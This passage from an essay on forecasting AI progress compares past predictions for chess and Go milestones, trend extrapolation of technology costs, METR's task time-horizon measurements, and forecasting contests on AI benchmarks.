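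Deep Blue won in 1997. When Horgan asked about the missed date, the team's manager, Chung-Jen Tan, said the project had taken longer than expected. Campbell objected that many readers had misread the article's graph, which came with careful conditions. He had a point, since "as soon as" gives an earliest date, not a best estimate. The thesis students also missed their best-case dates, taking twice as long on average, while the chess win took nearly seven years instead of two.

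The builders had also planned for hardware that could examine a billion positions per second, but Deep Blue examined 200 million, according to *The Implications of Deep Blue vs Kasparov* (Simon and Seirawan, 1997). That was still about 270 times Deep Thought's speed, so the formula gives a gain of about 620 points and a rating of about 3220. A player that strong should have scored about five of the six points against Kasparov, but Deep Blue scored three and a half. Six games are a small sample, but Levy's placing also suggests that extra speed added less strength near the top than the formula implied.

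The builders' forecast was therefore partly a plan, which depended on designing a new chip, making 1,000 copies of it work together and improving the evaluation of positions, all within about two years. The trend line through past ratings was more accurate because it already reflected how long such advances had usually taken.

### What the experts thought

At the computer chess world championship in 1989, 43 computer scientists and strong players predicted when a program would be able to defeat the human champion. Phelps and Whitley give a median of about 2000 and a mean of 2005, which excludes those who answered "never". Feng-hsiung Hsu, who designed Deep Thought, said 1994. Levy said 2014, twenty years later than his own extrapolation from the ratings.

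| Forecast | Made in | Predicted year | Delay factor for the 1997 win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell | 1957 | 1967 | 4.0 |
| Levy, from ratings | 1986 | 1994 | 1.4 |
| Hsu | 1989 | 1994 | 1.6 |
| Median of the 43 | 1989 | about 2000 | 0.7 |
| Levy, by judgment | 1989 | 2014 | 0.3 |
| Hsu and colleagues, earliest date | 1990 | 1992 | 3.5 |
| Robert Hyatt | 1993 | 2010–2020 | 0.1–0.2 |

Hsu's delay factor of 1.6 happens to equal the thesis students'. He was predicting his own machine, and most of those who answered were predicting someone else's, so the results resemble the experiment in which students were too optimistic and observers too pessimistic. The fit isn't perfect. Hans Berliner, the professor behind a rival machine called Hitech, predicted in early 1989 that Deep Thought's successor would be stronger than Kasparov within three years, as the New Zealand newspaper column *‘Deep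 Thought’ in chess* reported. He was more optimistic than Hsu. (The column calls him the head of the Deep Thought project, but Hsu and colleagues write that no faculty member working on computer chess had any connection with it.)

Robert Hyatt's forecast is the most instructive of the late ones because he knew the subject very well. He had written Cray Blitz, a former computer world champion. In 1989 he predicted 2000, but by 1993 he had changed his forecast to between 2010 and 2020 because of a problem that had puzzled him for years. A pawn with no friendly pawns beside it and no enemy pawns in its way sometimes wins the game and sometimes becomes a burden. He could usually tell which, but his program couldn't. He thought searching deeper would not be enough to beat Kasparov until programs had better chess knowledge.

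Deep Blue won four years later. Hyatt had found a real weakness and had assumed that someone would have to fix it before a computer could win. People use lists of missing abilities in the same way when they argue about AGI. In the 2023 debate, for example, commenters pointed to long-term memory and exploratory work. A forecast based on such a list can be too late if a system can succeed by being much better at something else.

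Top players underestimated the machines as well. In January 1988 Kasparov ruled out a computer beating a grandmaster before 2000, and Deep Thought beat the grandmaster Bent Larsen ten months later. The grandmaster Yasser Seirawan still expected Kasparov to win easily in 1997.

### Go

Go seemed likely to remain beyond computers for much longer. Campbell told Horgan in 1996 that people were so far ahead of computers at Go that the contest wasn't interesting. The next year the astrophysicist Piet Hut, a keen player, told the *New York Times* that it might take a hundred years or more for a computer to beat humans at the game.

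There were good reasons for this. A chess player has about 35 legal moves in a typical position, while a Go player has about 250, so the number of possible continuations grows far faster in Go. Chess programs can also roughly estimate who is winning by counting pieces. In Go, the value of a stone depends on the pattern of stones around it, sometimes across the whole board, and nobody knew how to write a formula for that.

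From 2006, Go programs improved quickly with a method called Monte Carlo tree search. The program plays out many partly random games from the current position to the end, counts how often each move leads to a win, and spends more time on the promising moves. By March 2014, Crazy Stone, a program by the French researcher Rémi Coulom, could beat a top professional if it began with four extra stones on the board. For an article in *Wired* that May, Alan Levinovitz asked Coulom when a program would win without the extra stones. Coulom guessed ten years, but added that he didn't like making predictions.

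Trend extrapolation produced a similar forecast. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that Go programs had been improving by about one dan (a rank for strong players) a year. If that continued, he wrote, they might beat the world champion in about a decade.

In October 2015, AlphaGo, a program from Google's laboratory DeepMind, beat the European champion Fan Hui by five games to none, with no extra stones. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players of his generation, by four games to one. This was less than two years after Coulom's forecast, a delay factor of about 0.2. Lee was not the top-ranked player at the time. Ke Jie was, and AlphaGo beat him in May 2017, so using that match as the endpoint gives a factor of 0.3. Multiplying Coulom's ten years by the delay factor of 4 from Simon and Newell's forecast would have given 2054.

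The forecasts did not account for deep learning, which trains large artificial neural networks on examples. DeepMind kept the tree search but added two such networks. The first learned to suggest moves, initially by imitating strong human players' moves in about 30 million positions and then by playing against versions of itself. It narrowed the 250 legal moves to a few worth considering. The second learned from self-play games to estimate who would win from a given position, the judgment that nobody had been able to write down. In DeepMind's tests, the version running on a single computer won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs.

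It was possible to foresee this change. Deep learning had transformed image recognition in 2012, and a Go board is in some ways like a small picture. In December 2014, seven months after the *Wired* article, two research groups reported networks that could often predict experts' moves and could beat an older Go program without searching ahead. But someone looking only at the record of Go programs would have seen steady progress from tree search, because the new method came from another field and had a large company's computing power and staff behind it.

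### Measures that match their targets

In chess and Go, the target was a point on the same scale that measured progress. To match the champion, a chess program had to reach the champion's rating, and Levy knew roughly what that was in 1986. He didn't have to estimate any work remaining after the trend line reached that rating, except for the possibility that Kasparov would find weaknesses other opponents had missed. This made the chess forecast unusually easy to check and probably helped make it accurate. Go ranks also measured the right thing, but that wasn't enough to make the forecast accurate because the pace of progress changed.

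Chess and Go are too few cases to establish a typical delay factor for AI, especially since the factors for their forecasts range from about 0.1 to 4. They do show that AI milestones don't always arrive later than forecast. AGI forecasters face the risk that the pace of progress will change, as it did in Go, and they don't have the clear target that chess forecasters had.

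## Trend forecasts for solar power, computer chips and AI task length

In the 2023 debate, Kokotajlo argued that a forecast made by extending a measured trend needs no extra time for the planning fallacy. We can test this on thousands of such forecasts for the prices of ordinary technologies, compared with only a handful for chess and Go. Many products get cheaper at a fairly steady rate for decades, and anyone with the old prices can calculate what extending the trend would have predicted.

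### How far trend forecasts miss

Farmer and Lafond (2015) ran this test in *How predictable is technological progress?* They gathered yearly costs or prices for 66 technologies, including transistors, solar modules, polyester and Japanese beer, and kept the 53 that had clearly become cheaper. For each past date, they calculated the average yearly change in cost using only the six years of data up to that date, then extended it for up to 20 years. This produced 6,391 forecasts whose outcomes they already knew.

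They treated the logarithm of the cost as a random walk with drift. A steady percentage fall in cost makes a straight line on a logarithmic scale, and the random walk adds noise to that line. If *y*<sub>t</sub> is the log of the cost in year *t*, then

*y*<sub>t</sub> = *y*<sub>t−1</sub> + μ + *n*<sub>t</sub>.

Here μ is the average yearly change, which is negative for a technology that gets cheaper, and *n*<sub>t</sub> is that year's random shock. Each year starts where the last one ended, so a bad year delays all later progress.

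The forecast for τ years ahead is today's value plus τ times the average change over the past *m* years. Its mean squared error grows roughly in proportion to

τ + τ<sup>2</sup>/*m*.

The first term comes from future shocks, which accumulate. The second comes from misjudging the slope, which adds more error the further ahead the forecast goes. The two terms are equal when τ = *m*, so misjudging the slope becomes the main source of error once a forecast covers a longer period than the record behind it. With *m* = 5, the value in most of the tests, the typical error at 20 years is about nine times the error at one year. The real errors grew at about the predicted rate, but their mean square was roughly twice what this simple version implies. Good and bad years tend to come in runs, and Farmer and Lafond added a term to allow for that.

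For the planning fallacy, the direction of the errors matters more than their size. Farmer and Lafond found no statistically significant bias toward optimism or pessimism in forecasts up to 11 years ahead. Over longer periods, progress was slightly slower than forecast, though few of the records are long enough to test this well. Routinely adding time to the shorter forecasts would have biased them.

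The choice of technologies makes the test favor trend forecasts, because Farmer and Lafond picked the 53 by looking at their whole price records, including the years to be forecast. The 13 they dropped include nuclear electricity and crude oil, and a forecaster who had seen a few good years in one of those would have extended a trend that didn't last. In 2026, nobody extrapolating AI progress can know yet whether it belongs with the 53 or the 13.

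Dividing the typical error in cost by the average yearly progress converts it into years of progress. The table shows the results for ten-year forecasts, using Farmer and Lafond's estimates for each technology's full record.

| Technology | Average yearly fall in cost | Typical error of a ten-year forecast, in years of average progress |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 39% | 2.3 |
| Hard disk drives | 44% | 2.9 |
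| DRAM (computer memory) | 36% | 4.1 |
| Solar modules | 10% | 7.3 |

By this estimate, about one in six ten-year solar forecasts would be followed by less than three years' worth of normal progress, and about one in six by more than 17 years' worth. For transistors, the same limits are about eight and twelve years. Kokotajlo's example was Moore's law, which is unusually regular. A less regular trend gives a less reliable date, but that alone is not a reason to make the forecast later.

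Cost trends also differ greatly between energy technologies. In 2013 dollars, a watt of solar capacity cost about $1,910 in 1956 and $0.82 in 2013. Nuclear power, which appeared at about the same time, became two or three times more expensive, while coal cost about the same as it had in 1890. For several decades, experts underestimated US nuclear costs by a factor of about three. That looks like the optimism Flyvbjerg found in forecasts for public works, and extrapolating from the rising costs might have prevented some of it.

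Farmer and Lafond used 33 yearly price changes to forecast the price of solar modules. Their central forecast falls by about 10% a year, to roughly $0.15 a watt in 2030. Although the record is long and progress was steady, their formula gives a wide 95% range for 2030, from about $0.02 to $1.18 a watt, and a 5% chance that modules would cost more in 2030 than in 2013.

### How METR measures task length

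AI has no price series for general ability. The nearest thing is METR's time horizon, which Kwa and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a regularly updated page, explains the procedure:

1. Skilled professionals attempt each task, mostly in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. METR averages the times of those who succeed, and uses estimates where it has no reliable times.
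2. An AI model attempts each task six times, and a program scores the results.
3. METR fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human time.

The curve has the form

*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*H*)<sup>β</sup>),

where *t* is the human time, *H* is the 50% time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon measures difficulty, and has nothing to do with how long the AI works. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

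The same curve gives an 80% horizon of *H*/4<sup>1/β</sup>, which is always shorter than the 50% horizon *H*. METR finds very similar growth at both levels, so requiring higher reliability mostly delays the date a given horizon is reached by a fixed amount. For example, if the 80% horizon were a quarter of the 50% horizon, it would reach any given task length two doubling times later.

The next table shows how the 50% horizon has grown. The first five rows come from Time Horizon 1.1, a larger set of tasks that METR (2026) introduced in January. The last row comes from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026), after METR had corrected a statistical mistake that affected its earlier values. OpenAI made the GPT models and o3, and Anthropic made the Claude models.

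| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5–1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5–66 hours |

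In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its task-length measurements. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus puts the model's task length at 16 hours in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*. When METR added the model, it also warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

### How fast the horizon doubles

The doubling time depends on where the trend line starts and which set of tasks METR uses:

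| Trend starts in | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The first figure for Time Horizon 1.1 uses the original values for the oldest models, which METR didn't retest. The doubling times to choose from are about six and a half months, a little over four months, and three months.

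Part of the difference comes from METR changing its tasks, which lowered its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%. This makes the trend line steeper even though the models are the same. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) compares the seven models that have both old and new values and finds that one doubling on the old tasks corresponds to about 1.2 doublings on the new ones. Dividing the old doubling time since 2024 by 1.2 gives about 90 days, almost exactly the new figure, so the new tasks seem to account for nearly all of the apparent speedup between the two versions. Seven models are too few to be sure, however, and Costa's interval for the 1.2 ratio runs from 1.02 to 1.39.

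They don't account for the faster pace since 2024, which shows up with both sets of tasks. But there may be another distortion. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalyzed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks, without assuming that each tenfold increase in the time a task takes humans makes it harder for an AI by the same amount. Difficulty hardly rose between tasks that take humans two minutes and those that take 30, so going from three minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

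GPT-4 was at the bottom of that easy stretch in 2023, and leading models had passed the top of it by the end of 2024, so a trend line that includes those years may be too steep. A rough check is to compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Claude Opus 4.5, which are both beyond the easy stretch. Between them, the horizon rose from 60 to 320 minutes in nine months, doubling about every 3.7 months. Two models with wide intervals are too little data to establish a trend, but they give no sign that the recent speed came only from the easy stretch.

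Lewis (2026) makes a broader version of this complaint in *General capability*, arguing that no measure of AI ability has equal-sized units the way the Celsius scale does. Assigning different numbers to the levels doesn't change when a model reaches each one, but it does change the forecast made by extending a straight line through the earlier levels. Whether progress "continues at the same rate" therefore depends on the measure as well as on AI.

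### Uncertainty about the level

Errors in the level of the time horizon affect a forecast less than errors in its growth rate. In a LessWrong reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for human testers who failed and for tasks that few people had attempted. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times had a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people. That is 1.2 doublings, which would shift a forecast by about five months at a four-month doubling time.

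Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon is harder to estimate. Its interval of 5 to 66 hours spans 3.7 doublings, or 15 months of progress at the faster pace. METR needs tasks that a model fails in order to find its limit, and it was running out of them. Time Horizon 1.1 contains 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for only five. Sarma and colleagues note that leading AI benchmarks often stop distinguishing between the best models within two years of release, and Time Horizon 1.1 needed a warning about its ceiling after a little over three months.

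METR has since made the tests harder. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published new results in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that they "are getting harder to measure". The new suite has much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes a report in *MIT Technology Review*. Some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models do worse on work that requires judgment. AI models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful, and the models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

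Much of this evidence comes from one source, METR. It supplied 52 of the 71 substantive measurements in Costa's audit, a single-author preprint covering 62 AI systems up to August 2026. Those 52 results share one team's tasks and scoring methods, so they aren't independent confirmations, and a smooth line through them is weaker evidence than it looks. Only seven systems had both a METR horizon and a public estimate of the computing power used in training, which makes it hard to tell how much of the trend is due to increased computing power. Costa concludes that a forecast date depends on the particular version of the test behind it, not that forecasting is impossible.

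### From 16 hours to a month or a year

With those reservations, suppose the horizon stood at 16 hours in May 2026 and keeps doubling at a constant rate. The formula from the 2023 debate then gives these waits:

| Task length that counts as the goal | Doublings needed | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| A working month (167 hours) | 3.4 | 14 months (mid-2027) | 24 months (spring 2028) |
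| A working year (2,000 hours) | 7.0 | 28 months (autumn 2028) | 49 months (mid-2030) |

The wait doubles if the goal is a year's work instead of a month's, though neither goal is a definition of AGI. Moving from the faster pace to the slower one multiplies the wait by 1.75.

The table also shows the effect of correcting for the planning fallacy. Multiplying 14 months by the thesis students' delay factor of 1.6 gives 22 months, which is equivalent to predicting that the horizon will double every 6.4 months from now on, close to its average pace since 2019. Justifying that forecast would require evidence of a coming slowdown.

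Farmer and Lafond's formula was for yearly costs, but the same reasoning applies to any noisy trend. The faster pace began in 2024 and has lasted less than three years, so a forecast that extends it for four years depends mainly on whether the slope is right.

### Benchmarks and real work

A better reason to move the dates later is that METR's tasks are easier than they sound. They are self-contained, come with clear instructions and have answers that a program can check. A two-hour task is what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours, not what someone who already knows the project could do. AI agents did worse on messier tasks, and their performance dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic scoring. Nathan Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the human times come from a very small and biased sample. Marcus adds that succeeding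 half the time is a low bar, and that being able to do software tasks isn't general intelligence.

OpenAI has published figures for the work its own researchers do. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the estimated success rate of agents working alone rose as follows:

| Human time needed | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The results ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

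Fitting METR's type of curve to these numbers, with each group of tasks placed at the middle of its range, gives a rough 50% horizon of 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. The doubling time would be about five months, close to the benchmark trend. But the horizons are much shorter than the 16 hours METR had measured by May, which is nearly three doublings above the October figure for OpenAI's agents. Some of that gap may arise because task length is measured in human working time, and a researcher who knows the project needs fewer hours for the same task than METR's testers would.

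Task length must double 6.2 times to grow from 2.2 hours in October 2026 to a working month. That takes about 25 months if it doubles every four months and 44 months if it doubles every seven. At the faster pace, the date moves from mid-2027 to late 2028, without any allowance for the planning fallacy.

Higher reliability looks further off. Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that at 80% success, OpenAI's real-world horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart imply, and that the gap is widening. The same rough curves support this, putting the 80% horizon at about 13 minutes in March and 16 in October, although both numbers lie far below the shortest tasks in the data and could easily be wrong. If Naam is right, the benchmark is misleading about how fast the real-world horizon grows as well as how long it is, and a forecast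 based on METR's doubling time is too early for any job where failing one time in five is unacceptable.

On the other hand, the success rates could understate the progress, because researchers may give their agents harder work as the agents improve.

### Why the trend may slow down

Some of the recent speed may be temporary. According to *METR Time Horizons*, an online post about the January update, horizons were growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024, and would probably return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. The post's explanation is reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success, often on tasks whose answers a computer can check. While reinforcement learning takes up a small part of a company's computing budget, the company can increase it tenfold without spending much more overall, but once it takes up a large part, it can grow only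 about as fast as the whole budget.

Beyond that point, growth needs more money, chips and electricity, and runs into the supply limits Cotra described in 2023. Reinforcement learning also works less well on tasks where success is hard to define or slow to confirm, such as choosing a research direction, so gains in coding and mathematics may not carry over to everything AGI requires.

The cost of running agents could also become a limit. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes an experiment in which six AI models, with a budget of up to $10,000 per run, tried to speed up the training of a small language model. Volunteers had already been improving the training for almost two years, and the easy gains were gone. The two best models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, found real improvements of about 1% and 1.5%. By METR's very uncertain estimate, human contributors needed roughly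 $2,500 worth of work for each 1% gain. The AI models were cheaper than people only up to budgets of between $0 and $3,300, depending on the model.

### Why it may speed up

A constant doubling time is also an assumption, and it can be wrong in the other direction. Suppose the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the last. Seven doublings then take 21 months instead of 28. If each takes 10% longer than the last, they take 38 months. In the accelerating case, any number of doublings takes less than 40 months in total, because the doubling times shrink fast enough for their sum to converge. METR tested this kind of accelerating curve on models released up to March 2025, and a plain exponential fitted much better.

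Since then, AI systems have begun to do more of the research that improves them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined whether this had affected progress. Luisa Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR spent 11 weeks studying the company's internal data. METR's best guess was that Anthropic's AI was improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that about 80% of the speed-up came from Anthropic's use of its own AI. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Cotra, who now works at METR but didn't take part in the study, calculated that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year.

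That condition matters most. A doubling of speed can happen once and stop, and the estimate covers only abilities that are easy to measure. Outsiders also can't fully check the estimate, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts the result but points out that the public models alone also fit a single jump with Claude Mythos Preview and otherwise steady progress. The acceleration is clear only when Anthropic's unreleased models are included.

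According to Mowshowitz, METR's team hadn't anticipated a substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. METR's central estimate is well above Greenblatt's range, though the low end of its own range is 1.3.

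## Forecasting contests on AI benchmarks

Greenblatt's estimate was one person's forecast. Since 2021, several organizations have asked dozens or hundreds of people to predict AI's scores on particular tests by a fixed date, then compared the predictions with the actual scores. These contests are the best evidence that forecasters expected AI to improve more slowly than it did, though some forecasts overestimated progress.

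### Contestants and questions

Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, set up the first of these contests in August 2021 and reviewed it a year later in *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022). Between 60 and 70 people used the forecasting platform Hypermind to predict the best score that any AI system would have reached by June 30 of each year from 2022 to 2025. They made predictions for four benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing AI systems:

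- MATH, the test of competition mathematics, which Steinhardt's own group had published
- MMLU, multiple-choice exams from high school to postgraduate level
- Something Something v2, a test of video recognition
- a version of the image test CIFAR-10 with pictures altered to fool the system

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make forecasts more accurate, held a larger tournament in 2022. Its 169 participants were either experts on subjects such as AI, climate change and nuclear weapons, or superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting tournaments. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews the first 38 questions to be resolved, out of 172. The AI questions among them covered MATH, MMLU, the QuALITY reading test and a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

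Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest asked its readers to forecast the year ahead, and 421 people answered. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes them as mostly junior people with some experience in AI. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2030, so the group was unusually bullish.

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a regular survey. According to the institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the panel has 60 superforecasters and more than 330 experts, including computer scientists and economists. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the institute's report on the fourth wave, covers forecasts from late 2025 about hard programming problems. In the eighth wave, the institute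 asked the panel about METR's time horizon at 80% success (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026).

In the table below, a predicted score counts as about right if it was within three points of the result. A predicted probability counts as about right if the group gave the actual outcome at least a 40% chance. These cutoffs are arbitrary, but moderately different ones would change only a few rows.

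| Contest | Question | Forecast | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt's contest, 2021 | MATH, June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% | Too slow |
| Steinhardt's contest, 2021 | MMLU, June 2022 | 57.1% | 67.5% | Too slow |
| Steinhardt's contest, 2021 | Video recognition, June 2022 | 73.0% | 75.3% | About right |
| Steinhardt's contest, 2021 | Altered images, June 2022 | 70.4% | 66.6% | Too fast |
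| Hypermind, July 2022 | MMLU, June 2023 | 72.5% | 86.4% | Too slow |
| Metaculus | MATH, June 2023 | 76.3% | 69.6% | Too fast |
| 2022 tournament | Actual MATH result | 9.3% chance (superforecasters), 21.4% (experts) | Happened | Too slow |
| 2022 tournament | Actual MMLU result | 7.2%, 25% | Happened | Too slow |
| 2022 tournament | Actual QuALITY result | 20.1%, 43.5% | Happened | Too slow; experts about right |
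| 2022 tournament | Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3%, 8.6% | Happened | Too slow |
| 2025 survey | RE-Bench: machine-learning research problems (human experts = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 | About right |
| 2025 survey | SWE-bench Verified: fixing reported software faults | 88% | 80.9% | Too fast |
| 2025 survey | Cybench: computer-security competitions | 62% | 82% | Too slow |
| 2025 survey | OSWorld: simple computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% | Too slow |
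| 2025 survey | FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% | About right |
| 2025 survey | Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | Too slow |
| LEAP experts | LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), 2026 | 14% | At least 33% | Too slow |
| LEAP experts | 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by May | Open, probably too slow |

More of these forecasts underestimated progress than overestimated it, but counting each forecast separately overstates the evidence because one model's scores can determine the outcomes of several. For example, GPT-4 set the 2023 record on MMLU, and a version of GPT-4 with extra mathematical training set the 2023 record on MATH.

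### The MATH surprise

The largest miss was on MATH. When the 2021 contest opened, the best score was 6.9%. Forecasters expected 12.7% in 2022, 21% in 2023, 31% in 2024 and 52% in 2025, and Steinhardt thought even that pace was surprisingly fast. The language model Minerva then reached 50.3% on June 30, 2022. Forecasters had expected that score to take about 3.8 years, but it took about 0.9, a delay factor of a little over 0.2.

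Minerva's result came out on the day the first round was scored. If it had come out a day later, the record at scoring would still have been about 7%, and the same forecast of 12.7% would have overestimated progress. The delay factor is a better measure because a one-day difference hardly changes it.

Steinhardt considered whether the forecasters simply hadn't tried. The prizes averaged only about $20 per person per question, and Hypermind's software limited how much uncertainty people could express. But he had also paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record, about $2,500 to forecast the 2026 MATH score without that limit. Samotsvety had given AI only about a one-in-four chance of beating Minerva's score even by 2026.

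A commenter on Steinhardt's review suggested checking how quickly scores rose on earlier benchmarks after they were published. On LAMBADA, the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year. Taking this outside view would have led to a forecast of faster progress on MATH. This is only one example, and the commenter picked it after the event, but it shows that the outside view doesn't always lengthen a forecast.

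### Forecasts after the surprise

*AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that Steinhardt's own forecasts for the second round held up well. The MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast and the MMLU result at the 66th, so he expected slightly too much progress on MATH and slightly too little on MMLU.

Part of his method was to list possible improvements to MATH scores and estimate how much each would add. He expected only some of them to happen, but most did. He also forgot that new models would train on more data, which made his forecast slower, and that a new model could have less specialized mathematical training than the old one, which made it faster. Planners in the classic experiments forgot mostly obstacles, whereas he forgot one obstacle and one source of progress.

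The crowd on the forecasting site Metaculus overestimated progress on MATH. According to Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset*, the middle half of its forecast for June 2023 ran from 70.7% to 79.5%, just above the result of 69.6%. Hypermind's forecasters still greatly underestimated progress on MMLU. Their median forecast was 72.5%, lower than the 74.2% that Steinhardt thought researchers could reach just by combining the strengths of two existing models.

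The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament also underestimated progress. In the first round, they gave only a 5% chance that the best MATH score in 2024 would exceed 55%. Minerva came within five points of that score in mid-2022. The superforecasters raised their forecasts in the second round, and a participant cited Steinhardt's results as a warning against underestimating progress again.

One participant in both contests declined to answer the MMLU question because they knew GPT-4's score months before the public did. Outsiders can therefore predict progress that is too slow without any psychological bias, because they can't see the best existing models. The delay before results become public might explain an error of several months, but not the three-year error on MATH.

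### Training for the test and leaked answers

High scores don't always mean that AI has become more capable in general, because developers may train a model specifically for a test. This concern applies to the 2023 MATH record, which came from training GPT-4 further on mathematics. It applies much less to that year's MMLU record, which GPT-4 set without special training for the test. Steinhardt credited most of the MMLU gain to a larger model.

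Forecasters can also allow in advance for companies training their models to do well on a benchmark. In the 2025 survey, some people predicted very high scores on SWE-bench Verified because companies were working hard to improve them. The median forecast was seven points too high. Training for the test is a good reason to discount a score on a narrow benchmark, but not a reason to dismiss every result that came sooner than forecast.

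A separate problem is that a model may remember answers instead of working them out if the test questions appear in its training data. Sarma and colleagues write that researchers have found this kind of contamination in many widely used benchmarks. It could have inflated scores on MATH and MMLU, whose questions had been public for years, and made forecasters seem to have underestimated AI progress more than they did.

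Contamination is a poor explanation for the Olympiad result, since the contest uses new problems every year. The tournament's forecasters also considered this result the least likely, with superforecasters giving a 2.3% chance of a gold medal by 2025 and experts 8.6%. A commenter on Steinhardt's first review noted that Metaculus had recently moved its forecast for a similar milestone from ten years away to seven. AI reached gold-medal level about three years later, which gives a delay factor of roughly 0.4 even for the revised forecast.

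### Too slow on AI, too fast on climate technology

The same 2022 tournament shows that forecasters weren't generally pessimistic about technology. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, both groups expected clean-energy technology to advance much faster than it did:

| Question for 2024 | Superforecasters | Experts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, per kilogram | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
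| Carbon dioxide captured directly from the air, in million tonnes a year | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.01 |

The domain experts were more optimistic than the superforecasters about both fields. That made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology. Overall, the two groups were about equally accurate.

Carbon capture and hydrogen production depend on building expensive plants, so they are more like Flyvbjerg's public works than like a test score. The AI results are more relevant if AGI depends mainly on better software, but the climate results deserve some weight too if it depends on power stations and chip factories.

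Individual forecasters in the tournament also failed to beat a simple formula that extended the existing trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it didn't clearly beat the formula either. This supports Kokotajlo's preference for measured trends, but many of the 38 questions were about things that change slowly or rare events that didn't happen, which are easy to forecast with a formula that predicts little change.

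### Forecasts for 2026

LEAP's experts also underestimated progress on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. Their median forecast for the best score was 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. By the time the Forecasting Research Institute published these forecasts, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had scored 33%. The institute counts that as the minimum result for 2026, even if models do worse on later sets of problems.

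A reader's comment on the institute's post makes this apparent error of four or five years less impressive. The set contained only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, while the previous leaders had each solved a different one, for a total of three. The forecast of 14% amounted to about two problems, so it missed by about three. With a sample this small, a standard 95% confidence interval for GPT-5.2's underlying success rate runs from about 12% to 62%, so its true rate could be close to the forecast. Contests on "the best score so far" also favor lucky results, because a record stands even if the next model does worse.

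The time horizon forecasts are harder to dismiss. When the survey opened on April 20, 2026, the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. Experts expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, superforecasters 3.5 and the public 3. On May 8, while the survey was still open, METR added Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours and 6 minutes. That already exceeded the public's year-end forecast and was 18 minutes short of the experts'.

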